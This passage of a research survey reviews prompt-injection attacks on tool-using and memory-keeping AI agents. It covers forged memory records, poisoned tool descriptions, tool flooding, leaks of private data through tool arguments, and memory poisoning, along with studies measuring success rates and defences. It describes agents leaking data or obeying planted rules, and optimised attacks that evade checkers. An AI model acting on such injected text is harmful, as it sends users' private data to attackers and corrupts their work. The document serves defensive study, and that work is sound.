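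The researchers next simulated an attacker who could see the probabilities and revise the text 24 times. Successes rose to 18 cases, or 3.5 percent, where success meant that Jev chose the attacker's option in at least three of five fresh calls. In 14 of the 18, the attacker's goal was an emergency dispatch, so a benchmark with different goals could easily give a different rate. Attacks also worked more often when Jev had been nearly undecided before the attack or when the attacker had written most of the text Jev was judging.

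This result is encouraging for Jev, but it is weak evidence about typed decisions in general. Wu and Lim tested one version of one model and did not run the same cases on a model that writes text. Their attacks were mostly commands written for ordinary agents. They did not test false criteria, which seem a more natural way to attack a component that only makes judgements. A spam filter can also choose only from a closed list, "spam" or "not spam", and that restriction does not stop it from choosing the wrong one.

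The small shifts in probability could matter too. If other software pays any invoice that scores above a threshold, an attacker only has to push a borderline invoice over it.

### Records of things that never happened

An agent's decisions also depend on what it believes it has already done. In forged reasoning, an attacker plants false records of the agent's own thoughts or actions. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with safety steps that an agent must complete before acting, such as validating the source of a medical record before adding it to a database. If the agent's memory contains a forged note that the validation is complete, the agent may skip it, which would be sensible if the check had taken place. The note can therefore change the agent's decision without giving a command or changing a rule.

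*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in all 50 trials on a medical-records agent, but in only 52 percent of trials on a question-answering agent and 48 percent on a shopping agent. The researchers think the rates were lower for these two because they could see competing evidence, such as search results or product listings, when deciding, while the medical agent had only its memory.

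Karamchandani and colleagues also proposed a filter that looks for suspicious wording, but acknowledged that an attacker who knew its patterns could evade it. Rahman and Kim confirmed this with reworded forgeries, which got past their version of the filter. Without a defense, these forgeries succeeded in about 98 percent of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44 percent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the threat grows as models become more capable, because more capable models understand the hints better.

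That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. It rests on three old models, and forgeries with plainer wording fooled all three every time. Rahman and Kim also say their 100 percent rate with these plainer forgeries reproduces the original result, but the original rates in two of the three scenarios were about half that, so their versions of the scenarios were probably easier to attack.

Their defence uses trusted code outside the model to log the safety steps that have actually run, so it doesn't need to judge the note. When the agent tries to skip a step, the code looks for a matching log entry and runs the step if there is none. This cut the attack's success rate to zero in every setting. It protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the log, and an old entry could let the agent skip a check that should be repeated because the data has changed. Always running the step was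 just as secure in the tests, so the log is mainly useful where repeating a check would use a lot of resources.

Both studies assume that the attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin. An attacker who can only send email would first have to get the agent to save the false record.

### Is logic-layer prompt control injection new?

In *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) define a class of attacks that place encoded, delayed and conditionally triggered instructions in memory, search indexes or tool outputs. The attack has four phases: an attacker injects the instructions, the system stores them, a later event triggers them, and the model carries them out. The trigger might be a keyword, a date or a user's role. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025), a follow-up paper that Atta co-wrote, distinguishes LPCI from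 immediate prompt injection by this trigger.

The delayed trigger does not distinguish logic-layer prompt control injection (LPCI) from other stored injections, which also wait until something brings them back into the context. Atta and colleagues compare LPCI to a logic bomb, malicious code that lies dormant until some condition is met, and cite a 2024 demonstration of planting instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Their account also covers injected text that takes effect immediately and malicious tools that imitate real ones. If the delay is optional, little remains to define a new class. *Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Huang, Atta and Mehmood, 2026) still presents LPCI as a novel class, but "stored injection with a delayed trigger" describes the distinctive cases more clearly.

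The test results are also inconclusive. Atta and colleagues ran about 1,700 tests on five systems. They report execution rates of up to 49 percent in the abstract but 71 percent in the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received 96 tests while the others received about 400 each. They also report that their proposed controls blocked 84.94 percent of attacks, exactly the share that ChatGPT blocked without them.

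### Injection or misinformation?

If a false statement can be a prompt injection, injection is harder to distinguish from an ordinary lie. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by the source's authority. They call text an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine, and misinformation if it makes a false claim about something the source does have the right to determine.

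A buyer has no authority over a platform's refund policy, so a buyer who invents one is making an injection. If the user only asks what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, and the buyer lied about the damage, the agent answers correctly by reporting the lie, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. The false criterion given to the spam filter is also an injection, because senders don't decide what counts as spam, whereas a sender who exaggerates a product's merits is only lying about the product.

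A detector built to catch injected instructions may not help against false statements. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests a detector on passages that contain no instructions but state false facts, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season. The detector caught 14.3 percent of these passages before it was trained on injected instructions and 0.7 percent afterwards. The training may have taught it to look for instructions but made it less likely to flag other odd text.

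Taken literally, the authority test covers too much. It would include an advertisement meant to influence a customer's own choice, and even honest evidence in a dispute. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by also requiring a harmful outcome that contradicts a source or decision fixed by the user's request. But two people who reviewed the proposed cases agreed on this condition only 84.7 percent of the time, less often than on the other two conditions (92.8 and 98.2 percent).

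Outside a benchmark, the user often hasn't said which source should determine the choice. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that looks for an apartment and recommends a worse one because of a prompt injection. A false rent in a listing is misinformation, but a statement telling the agent that this apartment best fits the user's wishes is an injection by the authority test. A claim that the apartment is ideal for families is somewhere in between, and people read such claims every day without thinking of them as attacks. The user may not have stated their limits either. *AgentAntibody* (2026) introduces tests in which an action fits the request but crosses a boundary the user never mentioned, such as a restriction on paying new recipients.

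An email with a supplier's new bank details is an even harder case. Only the real supplier has the authority to change them, but a fraudster posing as the supplier could send an identical email. The fraudster's email is an injection under the authority test, but the agent can detect it only as it would detect a lie, by checking with someone else.

The distinction is still useful because it suggests different remedies. An agent can reject a refund policy supplied by a buyer without knowing whether it is true, but it needs independent evidence to detect a lie about damage. Where neither check is possible, OpenAI recommends treating the agent like a customer service worker who will sometimes be deceived. A fixed cap on refunds limits the loss whether the buyer lied about the policy or the damage.

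## How do tools turn injected text into actions?

Injected text can cause harm only by changing some part of a tool call that a program then carries out. A cap on refunds works because an agent can pay money only through a tool call, and the program that runs the call can refuse it if it exceeds the cap.

### The parts of a tool call

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Each service runs a server that offers tools, and the agent's program, called the client, can connect to many servers at once.

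*Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, describes how models call tools. The client requests a list of tools from a server, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema defining the arguments it accepts. The model chooses from this list, and the client passes the model's call to the server and the result back to the model.

An injection can influence every part of this process:

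| Part | In the invoice example | What an injection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | A mail tool, a client list, a tool that checks bank details | Crowd out the genuine tools |
| Descriptions | What each tool does and when to use it | Add false rules, even about other tools |
| Choice | The agent picks the mail tool | Steer it to another tool or an extra call |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject, attachment | Change the recipient or add private data |
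| Result | A confirmation, or a client's reply | Supply false facts or orders for the next call |

Mistakes can easily pass from one tool call to the next. An MCP server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model copies into later calls. Agents therefore routinely copy values from results into the arguments of later calls, and an agent that has read a false account number may copy it too.

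### Which tools the agent sees and picks

An agent with access to thousands of tools can't read every description, so its program usually compares the request with the descriptions by meaning and shows the model only the closest matches. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) attacked this step by planting tools whose descriptions resembled many likely requests. The attack succeeded up to 95 percent of the time when planted tools made up about 1 percent of a large catalogue.

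If the attacker's tools fill the shortlist, even a careful model can't choose a genuine one. However, the attacker may have to publish hundreds of tools, which is realistic in open catalogues but much less so in a company's vetted list. The planted tools in the tests did nothing, so the harm was that the agent couldn't do its job.

Even when the genuine tools are on the list, advertising can influence a model's choice. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between pairs of tools. Adding uncheckable praise to a tool's description raised the share of trials in which the models picked it by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification helped only about as much as a single superlative. When the two descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool more often than the second, by about 72 percentage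 points.

Praise made GPT-5.4-nano more likely to pick a tool that could not do the job. It chose one whose numerical limit was too small in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with it. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The biases also differ between models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool in a smaller exploratory test.

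These results suggest that an attacker can attract calls by praising a tool in its description, without including a command that a filter could find. Haochuan Wang recommends that tool registries list each tool's limits in separate fields, keep sales text away from agents and randomise the order of tools. Using fields without sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49 to 88 percent. Randomising the order may be harder to adopt, because MCP guidance is for each server to keep its tool list in a fixed order so that clients can store and reuse it.

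### Why a description can work as an instruction

A model has to follow a tool's description to some extent to use the tool. If a mail tool's description requires dates in a certain format, a good agent uses that format. The descriptions of all connected tools also share one context, so one tool's description can include rules about another tool.

In a demonstration in April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers (*MCP Security Notification*). The tool's description contained false rules about email. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

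Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes a similar attack on a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server offered a fact-of-the-day tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but changed the next time the server started. When the agent later sent a WhatsApp message, it used the attacker's number and included the chat history in its context.

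The attack consisted only of text in the malicious tool's description, so the agent never had to call the tool, and running it in isolation would not have helped. The data left through WhatsApp itself, using a server that was working correctly.

The user had to confirm the message before it was sent, but the confirmation box showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the chat history was out of view unless the user scrolled. MCP recommends that clients show users a call's arguments before making the call, but this gives little protection if the important part is off the screen.

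The researchers then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection. This also worked, leaking contact information, but it was somewhat harder. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. That can't be true of every model, since *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found GPT-4.1 far more vulnerable to injections in results than in descriptions. The Invariant Labs posts are good evidence that the attack was possible in 2025, but they give no success rates, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

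Microsoft (2026) gives an illustrative case similar to the invoice example. A finance team's agent uses an approved outside tool to check suppliers' bank details. The tool's maker changes the tool's description, and the next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent includes a summary of thirty unpaid invoices as an extra argument in its call to the tool. The agent is permitted to take each of these actions. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review a changed tool description as carefully as a changed system prompt.

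### Poisoned descriptions in longer tasks

A tool description that an agent reads at the start of a job may lose its influence as the context grows. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEAL* with a 20-round task. A malicious tool's description included an instruction to use the tool when a certain condition occurred, and the researchers varied the round in which it occurred between sets of runs. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the beginning. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in early rounds but soon almost never did.

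The researchers then put a few words acknowledging the condition at the start of the agent's reasoning. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of calling the malicious tool rose from zero to about 90 percent and stayed high across the rounds. The agent could evidently still use the description, but didn't connect it to the current situation until its reasoning mentioned the condition. This fits evidence from other experiments that agents act on what they have just written.

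Next, Zhou and colleagues optimised the attack so that the agent would write such words itself. They tested two versions, one set off by planted text and one by contradictory tool results, in seven multi-round scenarios. The totals below combine the published rates for the scenarios, which imply 52 test cases per model:

| Model | Simple poisoned description | Optimised, planted text | Optimised, contradiction |
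|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 90% | 77% |

Optimisation made a large difference on Qwen but a much smaller one on Llama, where the simple attack already worked well. The paper's general claim that simple poisoning fades over many rounds therefore seems too strong. These scenarios were also shorter than the 20-round task, apparently six to ten rounds each.

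An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool, whether or not harm followed. The researchers optimised the attack on the models they tested, but report that the planted-text version also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. A checker based on GPT-4o caught every description that contained a plain injected command but missed all the optimised ones.

### Private data in ordinary arguments

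An attacker may only need to change the arguments of a tool call the agent would have made anyway. For example, an assistant may need a client's payment history to answer a question from the accounts department, but not be allowed to include it in a message to a marketing service. Permission to use the marketing tool usually doesn't enforce this limit, because it controls whether the agent can call the tool, not which facts the agent puts in the arguments.

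Dong and colleagues tested whether models apply the distinction. Five DeepSeek and Claude models had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income and occupation were in the context. The benchmark's policy did not allow these details in the tool call. In most sessions, an untrusted memo described them as required, with up to five levels of pressure.

Half of the 120 sessions leaked at least one detail, with rates from 20.8 to 75.0 percent depending on the model. These sessions leaked an average of 3.25 of the four details. The model saw a privacy rule in 90 of the 120 sessions, and 40 of those 90 still leaked. Under the strictest rule, which explicitly ranked the policy above any memo, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models leaked in eight of 18 sessions.

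The 50 percent figure includes twenty sessions that had no memo, only empty fields for the personal details, so it isn't quite an attack success rate. The published results don't separate out these sessions, and some leaks may have happened because models tend to fill in forms. The researchers also put the policy, the memo and the customer's details into one prompt without the usual role markers, so a real agent might do better.

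Claude Haiku 4.5's leak rate of 20.8 percent, the lowest of the five models, is also misleading because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable call and were counted as safe. Of the 14 responses with a readable call, five leaked data, or 36 percent. All the data was invented, and the researchers captured the calls before anything was sent, so the study measured what models would try to disclose.

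A user could easily miss such a leak. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the response text never mentioned making an exception to a rule. Someone who saw only a summary of the action, without its arguments, would probably think nothing had gone wrong.

### From a tool result to the next call

An injected email is harder to make work than a chatbot jailbreak, because the agent must choose the mail tool and supply the right address and attachment, while a jailbreak succeeds if the chatbot writes the forbidden text in any wording. Hofer and colleagues tested whether automated attacks developed for jailbreaking chatbots can also produce such a tool call.

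They adapted two existing methods. The gradient-based method needs access to the model's internals, while the search-based method needs only its responses and uses another language model to write and revise the attacks. The researchers took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each AgentDojo suite, which gave 80 pairs. They prepared four attacks for each pair, or four general attacks meant to work on many tasks, and tried each one six times. The success rates were these:

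| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-based, for one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Search-based, general | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Gradient-based, for one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| Gradient-based, general | 24.1% | under 1% |

The gradient-based attacks on GPT-5 were ones prepared on open models, because its internals aren't public.

Chatbot attacks therefore carry over to agents, but apparently less well. Hofer and colleagues contrast their results with jailbreak studies, which often report success rates above 80 percent. The comparison is rough because those studies used other models and goals, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an attack on an agent must produce an exact tool call. Access to the model's internals hardly helped. In two suites, replacing words at random worked about as well as using the model's gradients to choose replacements.

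GPT-5's low average attack success rate somewhat understates the risk from repeated attempts. At least one of the four general attacks worked on 30 percent of the task pairs, although none worked on the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out when preparing the attacks. GPT-5 often asked the user a question instead of acting, which stopped the attack. The successful injections looked like normal content or a necessary step in the user's task, while open attempts to override the task mostly failed.

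In AgentDojo, gradient-based attacks prepared on Qwen3-4B worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This seems to conflict with *SEAL*, which reports that attacks prepared on small open models also worked on GPT-5.5. The results may differ because the two tests defined success differently. In *SEAL*, the agent only had to call a tool that looked useful, while in AgentDojo it had to carry out a specific harmful action.

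### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Whether a hijacked agent can leak data depends on its whole set of tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. One server can provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could access private code, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can file. Researchers showed that an attacker could use it to steal private data.

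Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different sources. According to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Whether a tool for searching email is safe, for instance, depends on what else the agent can do. MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a malicious server can give false labels, and a label on one tool can't describe the combination.

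The invoice assistant has all three because it can open invoices, read email from strangers and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities should stop the theft, though it would also make the assistant less useful.

If the assistant had no access to private data, it could answer general enquiries from a separate public inbox, but it couldn't do the job the user wanted. The attacker's email might still make it send a message, but it would have no invoice to attach.

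If the agent had no access to untrusted content, it could send invoices from the accounting system to a fixed client list while a person handled the replies. It would never read the false preference. But the user would have to check the other sources too, since an outside tool's description or a client's note on an order form is also untrusted content.

If the assistant had no way to send data out, it could still read the replies and prepare invoices for a person to send. This keeps most of its usefulness, but it is easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave. Willison points out that loading an image from the web or giving the user a link to click can also carry data to an attacker. The person sending the invoice would also have to check the recipients, because the draft might include the attacker's address.

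The three-part rule concerns data theft, and other kinds of harm don't require all three parts. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without revealing any secrets. Removing the assistant's ability to send email also wouldn't stop it from saving the false preference in its notes, which could cause a leak months later if someone restored that ability.

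## What changes when the agent keeps a memory between sessions?

Once an agent has saved a false preference, deleting the email that carried it no longer helps. But that preference does harm only if the memory system retrieves it in a later session and the agent acts on it. In several 2026 studies that measured these steps separately, agents often stored an injection without acting on it.

### How a remark becomes a stored preference

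In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues describe memory as two operations around each session. Before session t, the system uses the user's request xₜ to search the memory Mₜ₋₁ left by the previous session, and it places what it finds, cₜ, in front of the request. Afterwards it updates the memory with a record of the session, sₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Here ρ is retrieval and U is the update. Because the record includes tool results, the stranger's email goes into the update along with the user's words. The update may extract facts from the record, summarise it, link it to older notes or rewrite those notes.

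Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four events that can make an agent write to its long-term memory:

- Text that the agent reads tells it to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges that some text qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses what happened.
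- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

Only the first of these requires a command that a filter could look for. In the other cases, the invoice email can get into memory just by looking like useful information. According to Dash and colleagues, the prompts for condensing a session typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and systems usually store entries without checking them. A summary can also easily lose the source, because "The user likes to have invoices forwarded" is shorter than a note that explains who made the claim.

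The claim can also gain authority, because some agents put their memories in the system prompt, where instructions carry much more weight than in a tool result. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. A user gave the assistant a link to a malicious page, and the assistant replied normally. But at the end of the session, the software wrote a summary that included the attacker's instructions, and it added that summary to the system instructions of later sessions. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the booking details to the attacker.

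This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate, and the researchers had left Amazon's optional protections switched off. Amazon replied that switching them on gives effective protection.

### Five memory systems and one poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo measures what happens to one piece of hostile text as an agent keeps working. Yang and colleagues combined AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Of these, 93 take all their tasks from one AgentDojo suite, and 31 mix tasks from the four suites. The last 31 are the same mixed sequences, but the memory is first filled with an average of 48 harmless conversations.

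The attack text appears once, at the end of one tool result, usually in the first session. Its goal depends on the suite: to send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer ten dollars or send a direct message. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems:

| System | What it writes | What it returns later |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on each session, with links to related notes, which it may revise | Up to five notes, including linked ones |
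| Graphiti | The session text, and facts about how people and things are related | Up to ten of those facts, without the session text |
| Letta | The conversation, an archive and short core notes | The core notes every time, plus up to five results from each of two searches |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Facts, search cues and the original session text | Facts, plus session text linked to them |

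Three measures follow the text through memory:

- The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the attack text after the session that introduced it. A paraphrase or a recognisable fragment counts.
- The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which the system puts such text into the context.
- Later-task reach is the share of all later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

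In general, an agent could do what the attacker wanted with or without the poisoned memory in its context, so reach would be the sum of two terms:

reach = P(retrieved) × P(acts | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(acts | not retrieved)

The published figures match the first term alone, so the agent apparently never carried out the attacker's goal in a later session unless the memory system had retrieved the text. For A-MEM, the calculation is 89.84% × 23.39% = about 21%. For Graphiti, it is 33.43% × 23.21% = about 7.8%. These are the results for all five systems on the single-suite sequences, before any refinement of the attack:

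| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted, given retrieval | Later-task reach | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, and the agent acted on about 23 or 24 percent of retrievals with each, so nearly all the difference in reach between these four comes from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the whole session but returns only the extracted facts. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the attack text was stored word for word but was missing from the returned facts. Memora can return the attack even when a search finds only harmless facts, because it adds the original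 session text linked to one of them.

Mem0 stopped more attacks at the point of saving to memory, probably because the model that extracts facts often left out the injected instruction. When the injected text did get saved, Mem0 usually retrieved it later.

These results don't show that graph memory is safer in general, because the systems return very different amounts of text, and Yang and colleagues compared each system as a whole, with its own search method and limits.

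The last column shows how concentrated the harm was. Letta's reach of 15.3 percent is close to its share of affected runs, 16.7 percent, which suggests that the attack affected few runs but recurred in most of their later tasks. This could happen if the injected text got into the core notes, which Letta shows to the agent in every session. With A-MEM, the attack affected far more runs but recurred less regularly.

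### How the text spreads to new entries

After each session, MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it sends to memory, so that old entries aren't just copied back in. The attack text still spread in all five systems. This can happen when an agent acts on a false preference and the session record includes that action. For example, if the assistant forwards an invoice because of a note, the record shows a forwarded invoice, and the memory system may save this as the way to handle invoices. Some systems also rewrite older, harmless entries when new material arrives.

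Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves an entry that the system created or changed in a later session. Propagation occurred in between 18 percent (Graphiti) and 40 percent (A-MEM) of the sessions in which the agent retrieved poisoned memories, usually alongside the original entry.

A user who finds and deletes the original note may therefore leave copies behind. The researchers also suggest that several entries that agree could make the instruction look like an established practice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. In their data, more copies were associated with more obedience, but obedience also creates copies, so the correlation doesn't show that the copies increased obedience.

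### Refined attacks and the usual success rate

Yang and colleagues also tested attack texts that they had refined for each memory system. Later-task reach rose with all five, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. The table compares this with the usual attack success rate, which covers only the session in which the text arrives:

| System | Success in the same session, plain → refined | Later-task reach, plain → refined |
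|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% → 19.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% → 4.3% | 7.8% → 9.3% |
| Letta | 24.2% → 25.8% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% → 9.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% → 24.7% | 20.4% → 29.8% |

The refined attacks did more damage in later sessions on all five systems, even though in the first session they were weaker on three and about as strong on the other two. A single-session benchmark can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order.

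Most of the gain came from the agent acting more often on what it retrieved. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose by only seven points, but the share of retrievals on which the agent acted rose from 23.6 to 64.1 percent. With Mem0, better storage also helped, as the insertion rate rose from 60.8 to 77.4 percent.

The researchers had refined the poisoned texts against GPT-5.6-Luna, but the texts also worked on three other models, to very different degrees. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the poisoned text came back in every later session, and the agent acted on it in 15 percent of them. With Graphiti and GPT-5.4-mini, it came back in 38 percent of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 0.3 percent. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models.

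### What a history of harmless sessions changes

Most of these tests started with an empty memory, which flatters the attacker, because the hostile text has little to compete with. The sequences that begin with about 50 harmless conversations are closer to the situation of a long-standing user. The fair comparison is with the same mixed sequences without that history:

| System | Retrieval, without → with history | Later-task reach | Runs with at least one later success |
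|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The history hardly affected how often poisoned text entered memory. It mainly made that text less likely to be retrieved, because harmless memories could now fill the same few places in the context. When A-MEM and Memora agents did retrieve the poisoned text, they were about as likely to act on it as before.

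Letta changed most, falling from the highest reach of the five systems to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core notes. A separate test fits this explanation: Letta's reach fell from 46.3 to 6.7 percent when the refined attack arrived halfway through a single-suite sequence instead of in the first session, a much larger drop than for any other system. New users of such an assistant may therefore be more exposed than long-term users.

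The lower rates are only partly reassuring, because a user might care more about whether any task goes wrong than about how many do. With Memora, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45 percent of runs.

### Does storing an injection predict acting on it?

The evidence suggests that how often an agent stores hostile text, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to its risk.

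Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models on documents designed to plant a fabricated memory about the user. They measured storage first. They then put planted memories among harmless ones and opened new sessions, so that even a model that stored very little got a full test of the later steps. The results below are for models that write their own memories. The last two columns cover sessions in which the false memory had come back and the user's request was related to it:

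| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, agent actions | Used, conversation | Used, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

In ordinary conversation, the two GPT models stored almost every false memory but used them least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest but used them more often than either GPT model. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, Claude had the lowest rates of both storage and use, but it still acted on 60 percent of the retrieved memories. Claude's protection came mostly from not storing false memories, so it would help much less if another program managed the memory and stored the text.

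How often an agent stores an attack is also a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is. Dash and colleagues tried six types of attack on two autonomous assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Their "attack success rate" counts only storage, so their headline figures don't measure harm. OpenClaw stored 67.9 percent of conditional commands and later acted on 13.8 percent of those. It stored only 18.3 percent of plain commands to remember something but acted on 44.2 percent of those. Overall, it stored and acted on 9.4 percent of the conditional commands and 8.1 percent of the plain ones, so the two types were about equally dangerous, although OpenClaw stored the conditional commands nearly four times as often.

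#### What the agent actually wrote down

Leong's tests help explain the gap. An agent read a planted compliance rule to forward email to an outside address, and in a later session the user asked it to prepare a status email. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both stored the attacker's address in all ten runs, but GPT-5 leaked the document once and GPT-5.1 leaked it every time.

Some models leaked nothing only because they had no opportunity to. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.6-sol leaked in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

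Whether these two models leaked seems to have depended on the wording of their notes. In 17 of the 40 follow-up runs, the memory contained a plain rule to forward email, and 11 of those runs leaked. In the other 23, the memory contained a warning or a reminder to verify the rule, or didn't mention the address, and none leaked. The wording may not have caused the difference, because a model that writes a cautious note may also be more cautious when it acts.

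A bug in an early version of Leong's software provides stronger evidence that the content of the note matters. The bug saved the name of each entry but discarded the rule itself. In tests on the same day, GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

Counting memory writes would have missed these differences. GPT-5.6-luna used its save tool in all ten runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the address only in security warnings. A monitor that searched their memories for the address would have reported those warnings as successful attacks.

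Leong's storage rates probably overstate how readily agents save such rules on their own, because the user had asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found.

#### Completed tasks with the attacker's choice in them

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent has retained a false rule. In one of its 288 cases, an imported note tells the agent which company to name as the recipient in future expense summaries. Someone removes the note, and in a new session the user asks for an ordinary summary. The agent names the company from the attacker's note, even though the expense record lists the correct recipient.

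The researchers ran OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had retained a rule that came from outside content, it adopted the attacker's choice in 59 to 76 percent of cases. In 56 percent of cases on average, it adopted that choice and completed the user's task with no visible anomaly, such as looping or contradicting itself. In those cases, the user would have received a finished document with one wrong value.

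These rates count only cases in which the agent retained the rule, so they don't measure how often an attack succeeds from start to finish. The first session also made retention likely by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention. Claude Code kept other files between sessions, so its memory may not explain every result.

#### Where the studies agree

The rates for acting on a stored injection look contradictory until one compares what each study counted:

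| Study | Stored | Acted on it | Which later sessions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, plain attack | 61–99% | 14–24% | All later tasks in which the text came back |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, related requests | 6.5–99.8% | 42–89% | Sessions in which the memory came back |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, unrelated requests | as above | 0–17% | Sessions in which the memory came back |
| Dash and colleagues, averages for OpenClaw and Hermes | 34% and 67% | 17% and 65% | One related request after storage |
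| Leong, 29 model endpoints | 0–100% | 0–100% | All runs, whether or not the agent had stored the address |
| Wang and colleagues, outside content | required | 59–76% | One related task after storage |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the later task relates to the stored text. MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many that give the agent little reason to transfer money or send a message. In its mixed sequences with Letta, the poisoned text came back about equally often in tasks from the attack's suite (58 percent) and in other tasks (55 percent), but the agent acted on it in 66 percent of the tasks from the attack's suite and 12 percent of the others. A false rule about invoices is therefore most dangerous when the user asks about invoices, which is also when it looks most like a normal part of the job.

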